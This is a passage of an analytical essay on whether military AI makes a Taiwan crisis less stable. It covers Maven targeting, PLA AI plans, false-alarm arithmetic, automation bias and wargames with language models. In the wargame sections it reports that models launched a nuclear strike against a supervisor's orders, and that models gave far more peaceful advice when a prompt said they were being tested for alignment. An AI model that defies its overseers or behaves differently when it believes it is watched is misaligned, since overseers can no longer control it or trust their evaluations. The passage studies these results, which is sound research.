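A blockade could still become urgent, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and its government would face a deadline as stocks ran down. Ships enforcing the blockade would be exposed to missiles, and American escorts would sail close to Chinese warships. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported the Pentagon's finding that in its 2024 exercises the PLA practised striking American forces in the Pacific as well as blocking ports. A blockade is less likely than an invasion to cause war in its first hours, but it would leave weeks in which an accident could happen.

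### Whether a war would spread

Stares and Sacks argue that a war over Taiwan would almost certainly spread beyond the island. They expect that if the United States joined, the fighting would reach Japan almost at once and most likely the Philippines too, because American forces would need bases in both countries. The United States needs Tokyo's consent to use its bases in Japan for anything except Japan's defence, but China might attack them before Tokyo decides. Allies would also bring their own weapons. Japan is buying 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Taiwan already has missiles that can strike deep inside China.

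They also describe ways either side might deliberately escalate the war. The United States might attack China's military base in Djibouti to draw Chinese forces away from the Strait. China might threaten or use tactical nuclear weapons to frighten Japan into staying out. A war could also begin elsewhere, for example if China seized Taiwanese-held islands in the South China Sea during a clash with the Philippines.

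Taiyi Sun reads Beijing's intentions differently in *Strategic Stability without Illusions* (2026). Interviews with elites in Beijing, Taipei and Washington suggest that China wants to avoid a "hot war", particularly one that brings in outsiders, and uses its encirclement drills to coerce. Many interviewees on all sides saw a possible window for conflict between 2027 and 2035, but about a quarter of the Chinese interviewees rejected the idea that war was inevitable. If Sun is right, Beijing has a powerful reason not to bomb Japan, because that would bring about the American intervention it fears. Stares and Sacks concede that the odds of Chinese pre-emption are hard to judge. Their argument is stronger for a war that the United States has already joined than for the days before it decides whether to join.

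Jennifer Kavanagh argues in Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* that the United States should replace strategic ambiguity with an explicit policy of not intervening, because a war could turn nuclear even if American forces were winning. This policy, if Beijing believed it, would remove most of China's reason to strike American bases, but also one of its main reasons not to attack Taiwan. A firm promise to intervene would discourage an attack on Taiwan, but give China more reason to strike the bases first if it attacked anyway.

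Stares and Sacks propose a bargain that would give both sides more warning of an attack and less reason to fear one. China would respect the median line in the Taiwan Strait again, pull back its ships around Taiwan and move some ballistic missiles away from the coast. The United States would withdraw some long-range weapons from the island chain that runs from Japan to Borneo, and stop exercises that look like practice for strikes deep inside China. Stares and Sacks accept that China might well refuse, because it would have to give up much of the military presence it has built up since 2022.

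## AI in surveillance, warning and command

The temptation to strike first depends partly on what leaders know about where the other side's ships and missiles are, whether it is preparing to attack, and how long there is to decide. Armed forces now use AI to assess all three. The tools include pattern-recognition software that picks ships out of satellite images, and language models that summarise reports, draft plans and answer officers' questions in ordinary words.

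### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir, an American data company, builds the Pentagon's main AI system, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the current version combines satellite images, other sensor data and information about enemy and friendly forces. It flags possible targets, compares the weapons available and offers a commander several ways to attack. Maven is meant to shorten what officers call the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that even before this year, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the Iraq War.

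According to Wang's *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (2026), the US military used AI more in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any previous war. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. While planners prepared the attack, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which drew on Washington Post reporting. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the number of users had doubled since January, and that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley also said Maven had replaced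 "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

On the first day of the US war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot say how much Maven, its AI targeting system, contributed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check each target, and that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. By July the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet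 Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

A war with China would test Maven in ways that a war with Iran could not. The PLA can attack the satellites and networks that supply Maven's data, and many targets would be ships and mobile launchers instead of fixed sites.

### China's "intelligentised" warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping described the PLA's modernisation in three steps. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons in large numbers, informatisation links them through computer networks, and intelligentisation uses AI to process the resulting data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. The articles were mostly about shortening the kill chain. Two writers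 from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed that commanders stop assigning weapons to targets in advance. Software would instead issue a continuously updated list of targets, estimate what each available weapon could do to them and assign the strikes.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to find and track ships, pick out submarines in sonar recordings and determine satellites' orbits. It also wanted systems that search news, social media and business data to forecast political tension and unrest abroad. It sought decision aids for commanders, partly because it doubts the quality of its officers. The requests show what the PLA wants, but most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six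 months, which suggests experiments. The dataset also leaves out classified contracts.

It is harder to establish how much AI the PLA already uses. Wang and colleagues found reports of many units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology went a little further by testing a "digital chief of staff", which combines language models with battlefield data, against five officers with an average of 12 years' service in a simulated beach landing. The system helped the command team act 43 percent faster and recalled vital information with more than 90 percent accuracy under jamming, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian summary of a South China Morning Post report. It also detected that information about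 the enemy's reserves was missing and recommended sending scouts. Accurate recall does not mean that the decisions were good, and five officers are a small comparison group. The researchers acknowledged that the system performs poorly when it has no record of a commander's past decisions.

PLA writers are divided over military AI. Some warn that they lack realistic combat data, that enemies could deceive their software with fake signals and maps, and that AI could trap officers in "information cocoons" where they see only the explanations it offers. One pair of writers argued that AI would change the fog of war without removing it. Others are more confident. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported that an August 2026 article in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, predicted that AI-enabled drone swarms would bring total battlefield transparency. Wang and colleagues found very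 little in the journals about escalation, a standard topic in Western writing on military AI. Officers may discuss it in classified settings, but the gap is consistent with a literature concerned mainly with winning battles.

### The BladeAI simulation

In December 2026 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on an attack on Taiwan simulated by BladeAI, an AI start-up in the Chinese province of Shaanxi. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, found the simulation in a promotional clip of nearly three minutes that the company had posted on its website in September. The simulated campaign is meant to win control of the air and blockade the central and northern Strait. It does not include occupying the island, although headlines referred to capturing Taiwan in 48 hours.

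The software works through nine phases, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 describes most fully. It starts by setting objectives and choosing Chinese weapons, then assesses Taiwan's forces and the weather. Next it checks the state of Taiwan's radars, runways, early-warning aircraft and missile batteries. In the phase that Weber found most striking, it ranks the most valuable targets:

1. a long-range radar station in the mountains
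2. Taiwan's nine batteries of Patriot PAC-3 interceptors
3. Chiayi Air Base, on the west coast
4. Hualien Air Base, on the east coast

For each target the software combines surveillance, jamming and missile strikes. After 24 hours it pauses to assess the results, and estimates that China would have 32 aircraft, 32 missile sites and three naval formations left, while Taiwan would have six aircraft, six missile sites and four airfields. It then offers conservative, aggressive and balanced plans and recommends the balanced one, which would destroy 80 percent of the PAC-3 defences and crater the runways at both bases, according to NDTV Profit's *48 Hours To Capture Taiwan?*. Taiwan has several hundred combat aircraft, so either the estimate covers only part of its air force or the software greatly overestimates Taiwan's losses.

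The clip shows that a Chinese company thinks there is a market for such a product. BladeAI also advertised the sale of a component to a PLA academy but has since removed the reference. If the sale took place, some officers may be training with the software. None of this shows that the PLA has adopted the plan, supplied the data or judged the results realistic. The target list is not secret, since any foreign analyst would put radars, Patriots and air bases near the top. Weber said that other Chinese firms offer simulations of submarine warfare or fighting in the South China Sea, but none had been as explicit about Taiwan.

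The simulation omits cyberattacks and American or Japanese intervention, and makes little use of the Chinese navy. Meia Nouwens, who studies China's armed forces at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought the narrow scope might be deliberate if the software is for training, according to Okaz's *48 ساعة لحسم المعركة.. محاكاة صينية تكشف سيناريو السيطرة على تايوان*. A classroom exercise can reasonably leave out the United States, but a leader who saw only its results might conclude that the war would be short.

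The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that Chinese officials filter out bad news before it reaches Xi, and that heavy reliance on AI could add to a false sense of readiness like Russia's before it invaded Ukraine. The institute infers this from how the Chinese system works, and there is no known case of AI misleading a Chinese leader about Taiwan.

### Taiwan's slow start

*Taiwan’s Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) reports that Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces are only beginning to use AI. Since 2024 the defence ministry has set up a Defense Innovation Office and an AI office, which is looking first at image recognition and cyber defence. The ministry has also announced a committee to classify the risks of AI systems and monitor their security.

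Chao and Bresnick reviewed everything that Taiwan's military journals and the defense ministry's think tank had published in Chinese on AI since 2023. They found nearly 50 articles, compared with nearly 90 on unmanned systems. About a third of the AI articles dealt with Taiwan's own problems. The Taiwanese writers complained that the ministry had no common AI framework or technical standards, so the army, navy and air force could build duplicate systems. They also identified weaknesses in digital infrastructure, data, cybersecurity, cooperation with industry and the supply of skilled people.

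In a crisis, Beijing and Washington would have the most advanced warning software, while Taipei would have the least time to act on a warning. American forces would also find it harder to share data with Taiwan's.

### Four premises

The argument that AI makes a crisis less stable has four premises:

1. AI shortens the time that leaders have to decide.
2. AI makes mobile forces easier to find, so each side has more to gain by firing first.
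3. AI warning systems sometimes raise false alarms.
4. People trust the software too readily to catch its mistakes.

If all four are true, a government that prefers peace could attack because of an error it had no time to notice. Easier targeting lowers F/S, the threshold at which striking first looks better than waiting. False alarms and misplaced trust raise p, the government's estimate of the probability that it will be attacked, towards that threshold.

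### Less time to decide

Strong evidence shows that AI speeds up military work. Maven's record in Iran shows this for a whole campaign, and the Chinese university's experiment shows it for one command team. Both involve officers choosing targets or moving units after fighting has begun. The premise is about presidents and party leaders before fighting begins, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy.

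AI can shorten the hours of searching and planning before a missile launch, though not the missile's flight time. Defenders use those hours to notice that something is wrong, so an opponent that expects to lose them may speed up its own procedures. Wang and colleagues list a faster kill chain as one likely response to Chinese progress, and each side could end up with less time because both feared being slow. Political leaders can still refuse to hurry. A US president does not have to match the pace of a targeting system, and after a collision or the seizure of an islet there may be days to talk. The pressure to act quickly would be worst if one side believed that missiles were already on their way.

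### Finding ships and launchers

Navies and missile forces survive largely by moving. Suppose it takes four hours to find a ship, identify it and aim a missile at it, but the ship can move far enough in two hours to spoil the aim. If AI cuts the four hours to 30 minutes, the ship can no longer rely on movement. When both sides gain this ability, each loses less in a war it starts (F) and more in a war the other starts (S). If F falls from 20 to 15 and S rises from 60 to 75, the threshold for striking first drops from one third to one fifth.

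Nobody has publicly shown that AI can do this against a capable navy or a hidden missile force. The procurement records show that the PLA is trying to find American ships and submarines, and some Chinese researchers fear that the United States will find China's mobile nuclear missiles. These hopes and fears aren't evidence of capability, but they matter in a crisis because leaders act on what they believe. In a RAND study of future warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding and finding as a contest that AI could reshape. Decoys, false radio signals and jamming can mislead software, and Wang and colleagues expect forces facing better Chinese sensors to rely more on deception. But deception adds to the danger of false alarms, because a commander who knows that the picture may be faked has less reason to trust reassuring signs.

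### False alarms

Most alarms from a very accurate warning system can still be false, because the event it looks for is so rare. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attack preparations and gives a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of days, and that in ordinary times an enemy is preparing to attack on one day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the system will almost certainly catch the one real case, but it will also raise about ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven, or 9 percent, will be correct.

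In a crisis real preparations are more likely. If the odds rise to one day in 1,000, an alarm is right about half the time. The calculation divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50

| | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Real preparations | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Chance of real preparations after an alarm | about 9% | about 50% |
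| Chance of real preparations on a day with no alarm | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 100,000 |

The thresholds in the previous section were 0.2, one third and 0.8 for governments whose losses if struck first were 100, 60 and 25. In ordinary times, an alarm means a 9 percent chance of attack, which is below all three thresholds. In a crisis, the same alarm means a 50 percent chance, which passes the first two, and only the government with well-protected forces would still prefer to wait. The system is no less accurate in a crisis, but an attack was already more likely before the alarm.

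Preparations do not always lead to an attack, since a government may be exercising, bluffing or protecting itself. If only half of them do, the 50 percent becomes a 25 percent chance of attack, which still exceeds the lowest threshold but not the middle one. A crisis also brings more flights, ship movements and radio traffic, so the system is likely to give more false alarms than in peacetime. If false alarms occur on 1 percent of days instead of 0.1 percent, an alarm in a crisis is right only 9 percent of the time. Leaders who still believed the peacetime figure would greatly overestimate the danger.

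China has never attacked Taiwan's main island, so engineers cannot measure how well an AI warning system would detect preparations for such an attack. The system would have to learn from exercises, simulations and other wars, and writers in the PLA already complain that it has too little real combat data.

False alarms are well documented. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use modern AI, reported an American nuclear strike that was not happening, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a review of automation in nuclear forces, optimists argue that AI could reduce false alarms and missed attacks by processing far more data than people can, while pessimists reply that automated systems have repeatedly failed in other fields and that a failure here could be catastrophic. There is no public record of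 how often a modern AI system gives false warning of an attack, so analysts have to rely on Cold War experience.

Software that interprets politics could mislead in the same way. Probasco and colleagues warn that if governments increasingly use AI to interpret world events, their rivals will find it harder to predict how a signal will be understood. A forecasting system that reads social media would have to estimate whether a post like Hu Xijin's tweet about Pelosi's plane reflected Beijing's position, and might present a guess as a precise probability. The PLA has also requested software to make fake videos and software to detect them. A well-timed fake could set off an alarm even if the system worked as designed.

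### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Trusting automated systems too much or too little has cost lives. In 2003 two accidents involving the American Patriot air defence system killed three people, after the system misidentified friendly aircraft and established practice favoured its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under stress.

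The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy after seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. Participants who knew a little about AI relied on it most, changing their answers about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and about 16 percent for those with the most. Changing an answer can be sensible, so these figures measure reliance and don't show how often participants were wrong.

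In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

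The cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice, rejecting correct recommendations in 44.4 percent of trials against 45.1 percent for civilians. Both figures are probably too high. According to the paper, they cover only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 trials are about as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser. Many of the "rejections" may have come from cadets who had already answered correctly.

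These results weaken the premise that soldiers will simply obey AI. Kahn and colleagues call them the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they should be generalized with caution. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, although they still did better after the analysis controlled for this. Nobody was in danger, and the test could not measure failures to act when the AI stays silent, which is the error that would matter most in a surprise attack. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an officer can be told the same about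 a system that nobody has tested against a real opponent.

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. A warning system that had been right for years could therefore have the least vigilant operators when it failed. Chinese officers may be more prone to these errors than West Point cadets, because the PLA wants AI partly to make up for its officers' weaknesses, and writers in its own journals complain that many officers understand AI poorly. However, no published experiment has tested Chinese officers.

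### How AI could calm a crisis

Governments misread each other even without AI, as Washington and Beijing did over Pelosi's visit. Advocates of military AI argue that better information would correct more mistakes than it caused, and the warning example gives this argument considerable support.

The system in the example raises no alarm on about 998 of every 1,000 crisis days. Each day without an alarm cuts the estimated chance of hidden preparations from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A leader who trusts the system therefore has good reason to wait before deciding, while a leader without one has to rely on rumour and worst-case guesses. This matters around Taiwan, where constant Chinese patrols have made the usual signs of an attack harder to recognise. The PLA has also requested software that learns the normal pattern of traffic at sea, which could similarly help Beijing recognise that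 an American deployment was routine.

AI can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose that ten hours pass between the first sign of trouble and the moment a president has to act, and analysts need six of those hours to interpret the data. If software does their work in one hour, the president has nine hours to decide instead of four. The speed that alarms critics could therefore leave more time to check the analysis, consult allies and telephone the other capital.

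Checking an alarm with a second system that examines different evidence can greatly reduce uncertainty. The crisis alarm described earlier is right half the time. If a second system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of real preparations rises to 99.9 percent. If it raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 percent, far below any of the thresholds. The second system helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Two programs trained on the same satellite images, or deceived by the same decoys, could both be wrong.

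Better information could also expose bluffs. An army that plans to invade has to load ships, stockpile fuel and prepare field hospitals, while one that only wants to frighten Taipei can skip much of that work. Software that detected the difference could keep Washington from answering a show of force by dispersing aircraft, which Beijing might take for the start of a war. But a government that feels certain the other is bluffing may push harder, and a bluffer who expects exposure may feel obliged to make real preparations.

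The evidence for this optimistic case is no better than the evidence against it. Nobody has shown AI calming a real crisis between major powers. The West Point results suggest that training can produce fairly careful users, and Maven shows that software can free up staff time. In Iran, commanders used that time to strike more targets, but they were already at war, and governments trying to avoid a war might use the time differently.

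Satellite evidence that the other side is not preparing to attack lowers p, but the same satellites show where its ships and launchers are, which lowers F. Leaders' reactions also depend on how well their own forces could survive a first strike. A government that would lose 25 if struck first can receive the 50 percent alarm and still wait for a second system to report. A government that would lose 60 has already passed its threshold and sees waiting for the second report as the greater risk.

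## What simulated crises show

Whether a frightened government would strike first depends on losses and probabilities that nobody can measure before a war, so analysts use wargames. Players take the roles of governments or commanders, receive a scenario and choose their moves. An umpire or a set of rules determines the consequences, and the players choose again. In recent years researchers have also had language models play these roles, partly because armed forces were starting to test such models as advisers.

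### What a wargame can support

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, divide wargames into those that teach and those that try to answer a question. Members of the US Congress played what looks like a teaching game on 22 July 2026. They had to respond to AI-driven Chinese cyberattacks on American ports, railways and airports during a Taiwan crisis, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026). Games that try to answer a question put people under pressure that a survey cannot reproduce. Panda and Reddie care most about how players reached their decisions, including which intelligence they discounted and whether working in a team made them more aggressive. Players explain much of this in the discussion afterwards.

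A wargame cannot give the probability of a real outcome, because its designers choose the scenario, the rules and often the decision to go to war. Even if an event never occurs in 24 plays, it could still occur in up to about 12 percent of plays over many more plays, at the 95 percent confidence level. More plays would narrow that range but would not correct a mistaken assumption in the rules.

### Human players and Taiwan

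The best-known public war games were run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, reports 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. In most of them the invasion failed and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and China also lost heavily. Because the games began with the invasion and left out nuclear weapons, they are evidence about who would win a conventional war but not about whether a crisis would start one.

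CSIS later ran 15 games with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included nuclear weapons. The teams playing China felt the strongest pressure to use them when their invasion was failing, and some games ended in a general nuclear exchange. In 2025 CSIS ran 26 games of a blockade of Taiwan and concluded that the pressure to escalate was hard to contain, although a blockade may leave diplomats more time than an invasion.

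None of those games was mainly about AI. RAND had used a game to study AI's effects in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game set the United States, Japan and South Korea against China and North Korea in a future where AI and autonomous systems were common. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, and the researchers concluded that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that poor intelligence about an adversary's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only once the two sides are already fighting below the nuclear threshold.

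### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues put people and language models through the same fictional crisis, set in 2026. A US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces many small vessels from China's maritime militia. The players act as the National Security Council and advise the president, whose priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation.

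In the first move, players recommend a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well trained its crew was. In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the players' advice, and it has misfired and killed Chinese militia members. China then either seeks to escalate or tries to preserve the status quo, and the players must respond.

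The researchers recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds to play in 48 teams. They also used three OpenAI models that are now several generations old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to simulate whole teams of players. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

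Two other results matter more for using models as stand-ins for officials. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, and their discussions kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

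The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a separate game, held in December 2023, in which the AI was less escalatory than the humans. Researchers at George Mason University adapted a Stanford wargame and had a human council and an AI council each respond to growing Chinese pressure in the Strait. The humans kept raising the stakes and signalling that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The National Security Institute also reported problems with the AI's reliability. One exercise cannot overturn a study with 48 teams, but it is a reason not to treat the claim that models escalate more than people as settled.

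Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and lists of actions that students at American universities had used in four crisis simulations. One simulation, set in late 2025, covered the United States, China, Taiwan and three of their neighbours. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. Students and models both chose harsher actions as the crises went on, but the models justified their choices mainly in the language of stability and cooperation. An official who read only those justifications might miss how severe the recommended action was.

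### Asking the same question twice

An adviser whose answer changes when someone repeats the question is hard to use in a crisis. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured this with a modified version of the Taiwan Strait game. They described the crisis to a model and asked it to recommend a course of action to the president in its own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs, and repeated this 20 times for each of five models released in 2023 and 2024.

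Their measure builds on BERTScore, a program that scores how similar two texts are by representing each word as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context and matching the closest words. Subtracting that score from 1 gives 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated two answers as different in substance if they scored above 0.25.

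Each of the five models gave answers that differed in substance from one another. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models. Reducing the randomness in a model's word choice reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Even with no randomness, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning led to noticeably different advice.

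The score does not measure how dangerous the differences are. In a pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated defences and permission to use flares and sound cannons against the militia. Both answers are cautious, though a president's fleet posture would differ depending on which one he or she followed.

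*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also switch between nuclear and non-nuclear options when asked the same question repeatedly. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI put 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They asked each version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 percent of these prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

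Gemini gave the most consistent answers, which matched on 72 percent of crisis prompts. Yet it also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

### What pushes a model towards war

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which facts affect a model's decision to intervene. It used five scenarios that resemble recent or feared conflicts and seven facts that could each be high or low, giving 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in total. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, rated each combination 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade), and its average rating was 34.9.

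| Fact, when high | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support for war | +25.6 |
| Probability of quick victory | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths | −7.6 |
| Economic shock | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 |

Two of the five scenarios closely match Taiwan. In one, the model leads a nuclear power that claims a self-governing island and has massed an invasion fleet. This scenario had the lowest average score, 30.4, and international condemnation reduced the score more than in any other scenario. In the other, the model leads a power that the island has asked for help. This scenario had the highest average, 43.4, but it is unclear what a high score means there. Every scenario ended with the same question, whether to order an invasion of "Country B", and in this one Country B is the island that needs defending.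 The higher score therefore may not mean that the model is more willing to defend Taiwan than to invade it.

The study also ran four other models of the time on a scenario resembling Russia's attack on Ukraine. Average scores ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for a preventive war, hardly changed GPT-4o mini's score but added 19 points to Claude's. If Beijing came to see time as running out, the advice its planners got from AI might depend on which model they consulted.

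In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and a simpler test. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Their average willingness to go to war was 20.7 out of 100. Probability of success was the strongest factor for 17 of the 20.

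Chupilkin then added one sentence to the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing to fight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to nearly zero. Civilian deaths became the strongest factor for 12 models, mostly because those models gave less weight to the chance of success and domestic support, rather than clearly more weight to civilians. A defence ministry whose safety tests are obvious to the model may therefore see more peaceful advice than its officers later receive, though the result does not show that the models were hiding anything.

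### Nuclear crises between models

In the best-known early experiment, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight copies of a model each represented a fictional nation in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to attack (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at the start, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 later models, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

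*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more demanding game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear superpowers. Payne loosely modelled the superpowers on the Cold War, not on the United States and China. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

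At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed behaviour most. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six and lost every game against the other models. In games that would end on a set turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. The pattern is still relevant to Taiwan, where a blockade would set a date by which Taipei runs out of fuel, and analysts already discuss 2027 and 2028 as possible turning points.

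The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had made the move knew it was unintended. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident escalated to full nuclear war. When both sides are already acting close to the limit, an accident can be enough to cross it.

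Payne's 95 percent seems to conflict with the results of Jensen and colleagues, whose models chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of crisis answers. Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each would lead to it in nearly half of all games. The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's models faced an opponent that hit back, had many intermediate nuclear steps to choose from and were playing to win, while Jensen's models answered only one question. Jensen's models threatened nuclear use much more often than they chose it, with threats making up between 8 and 22 percent of their crisis answers, depending on the model.

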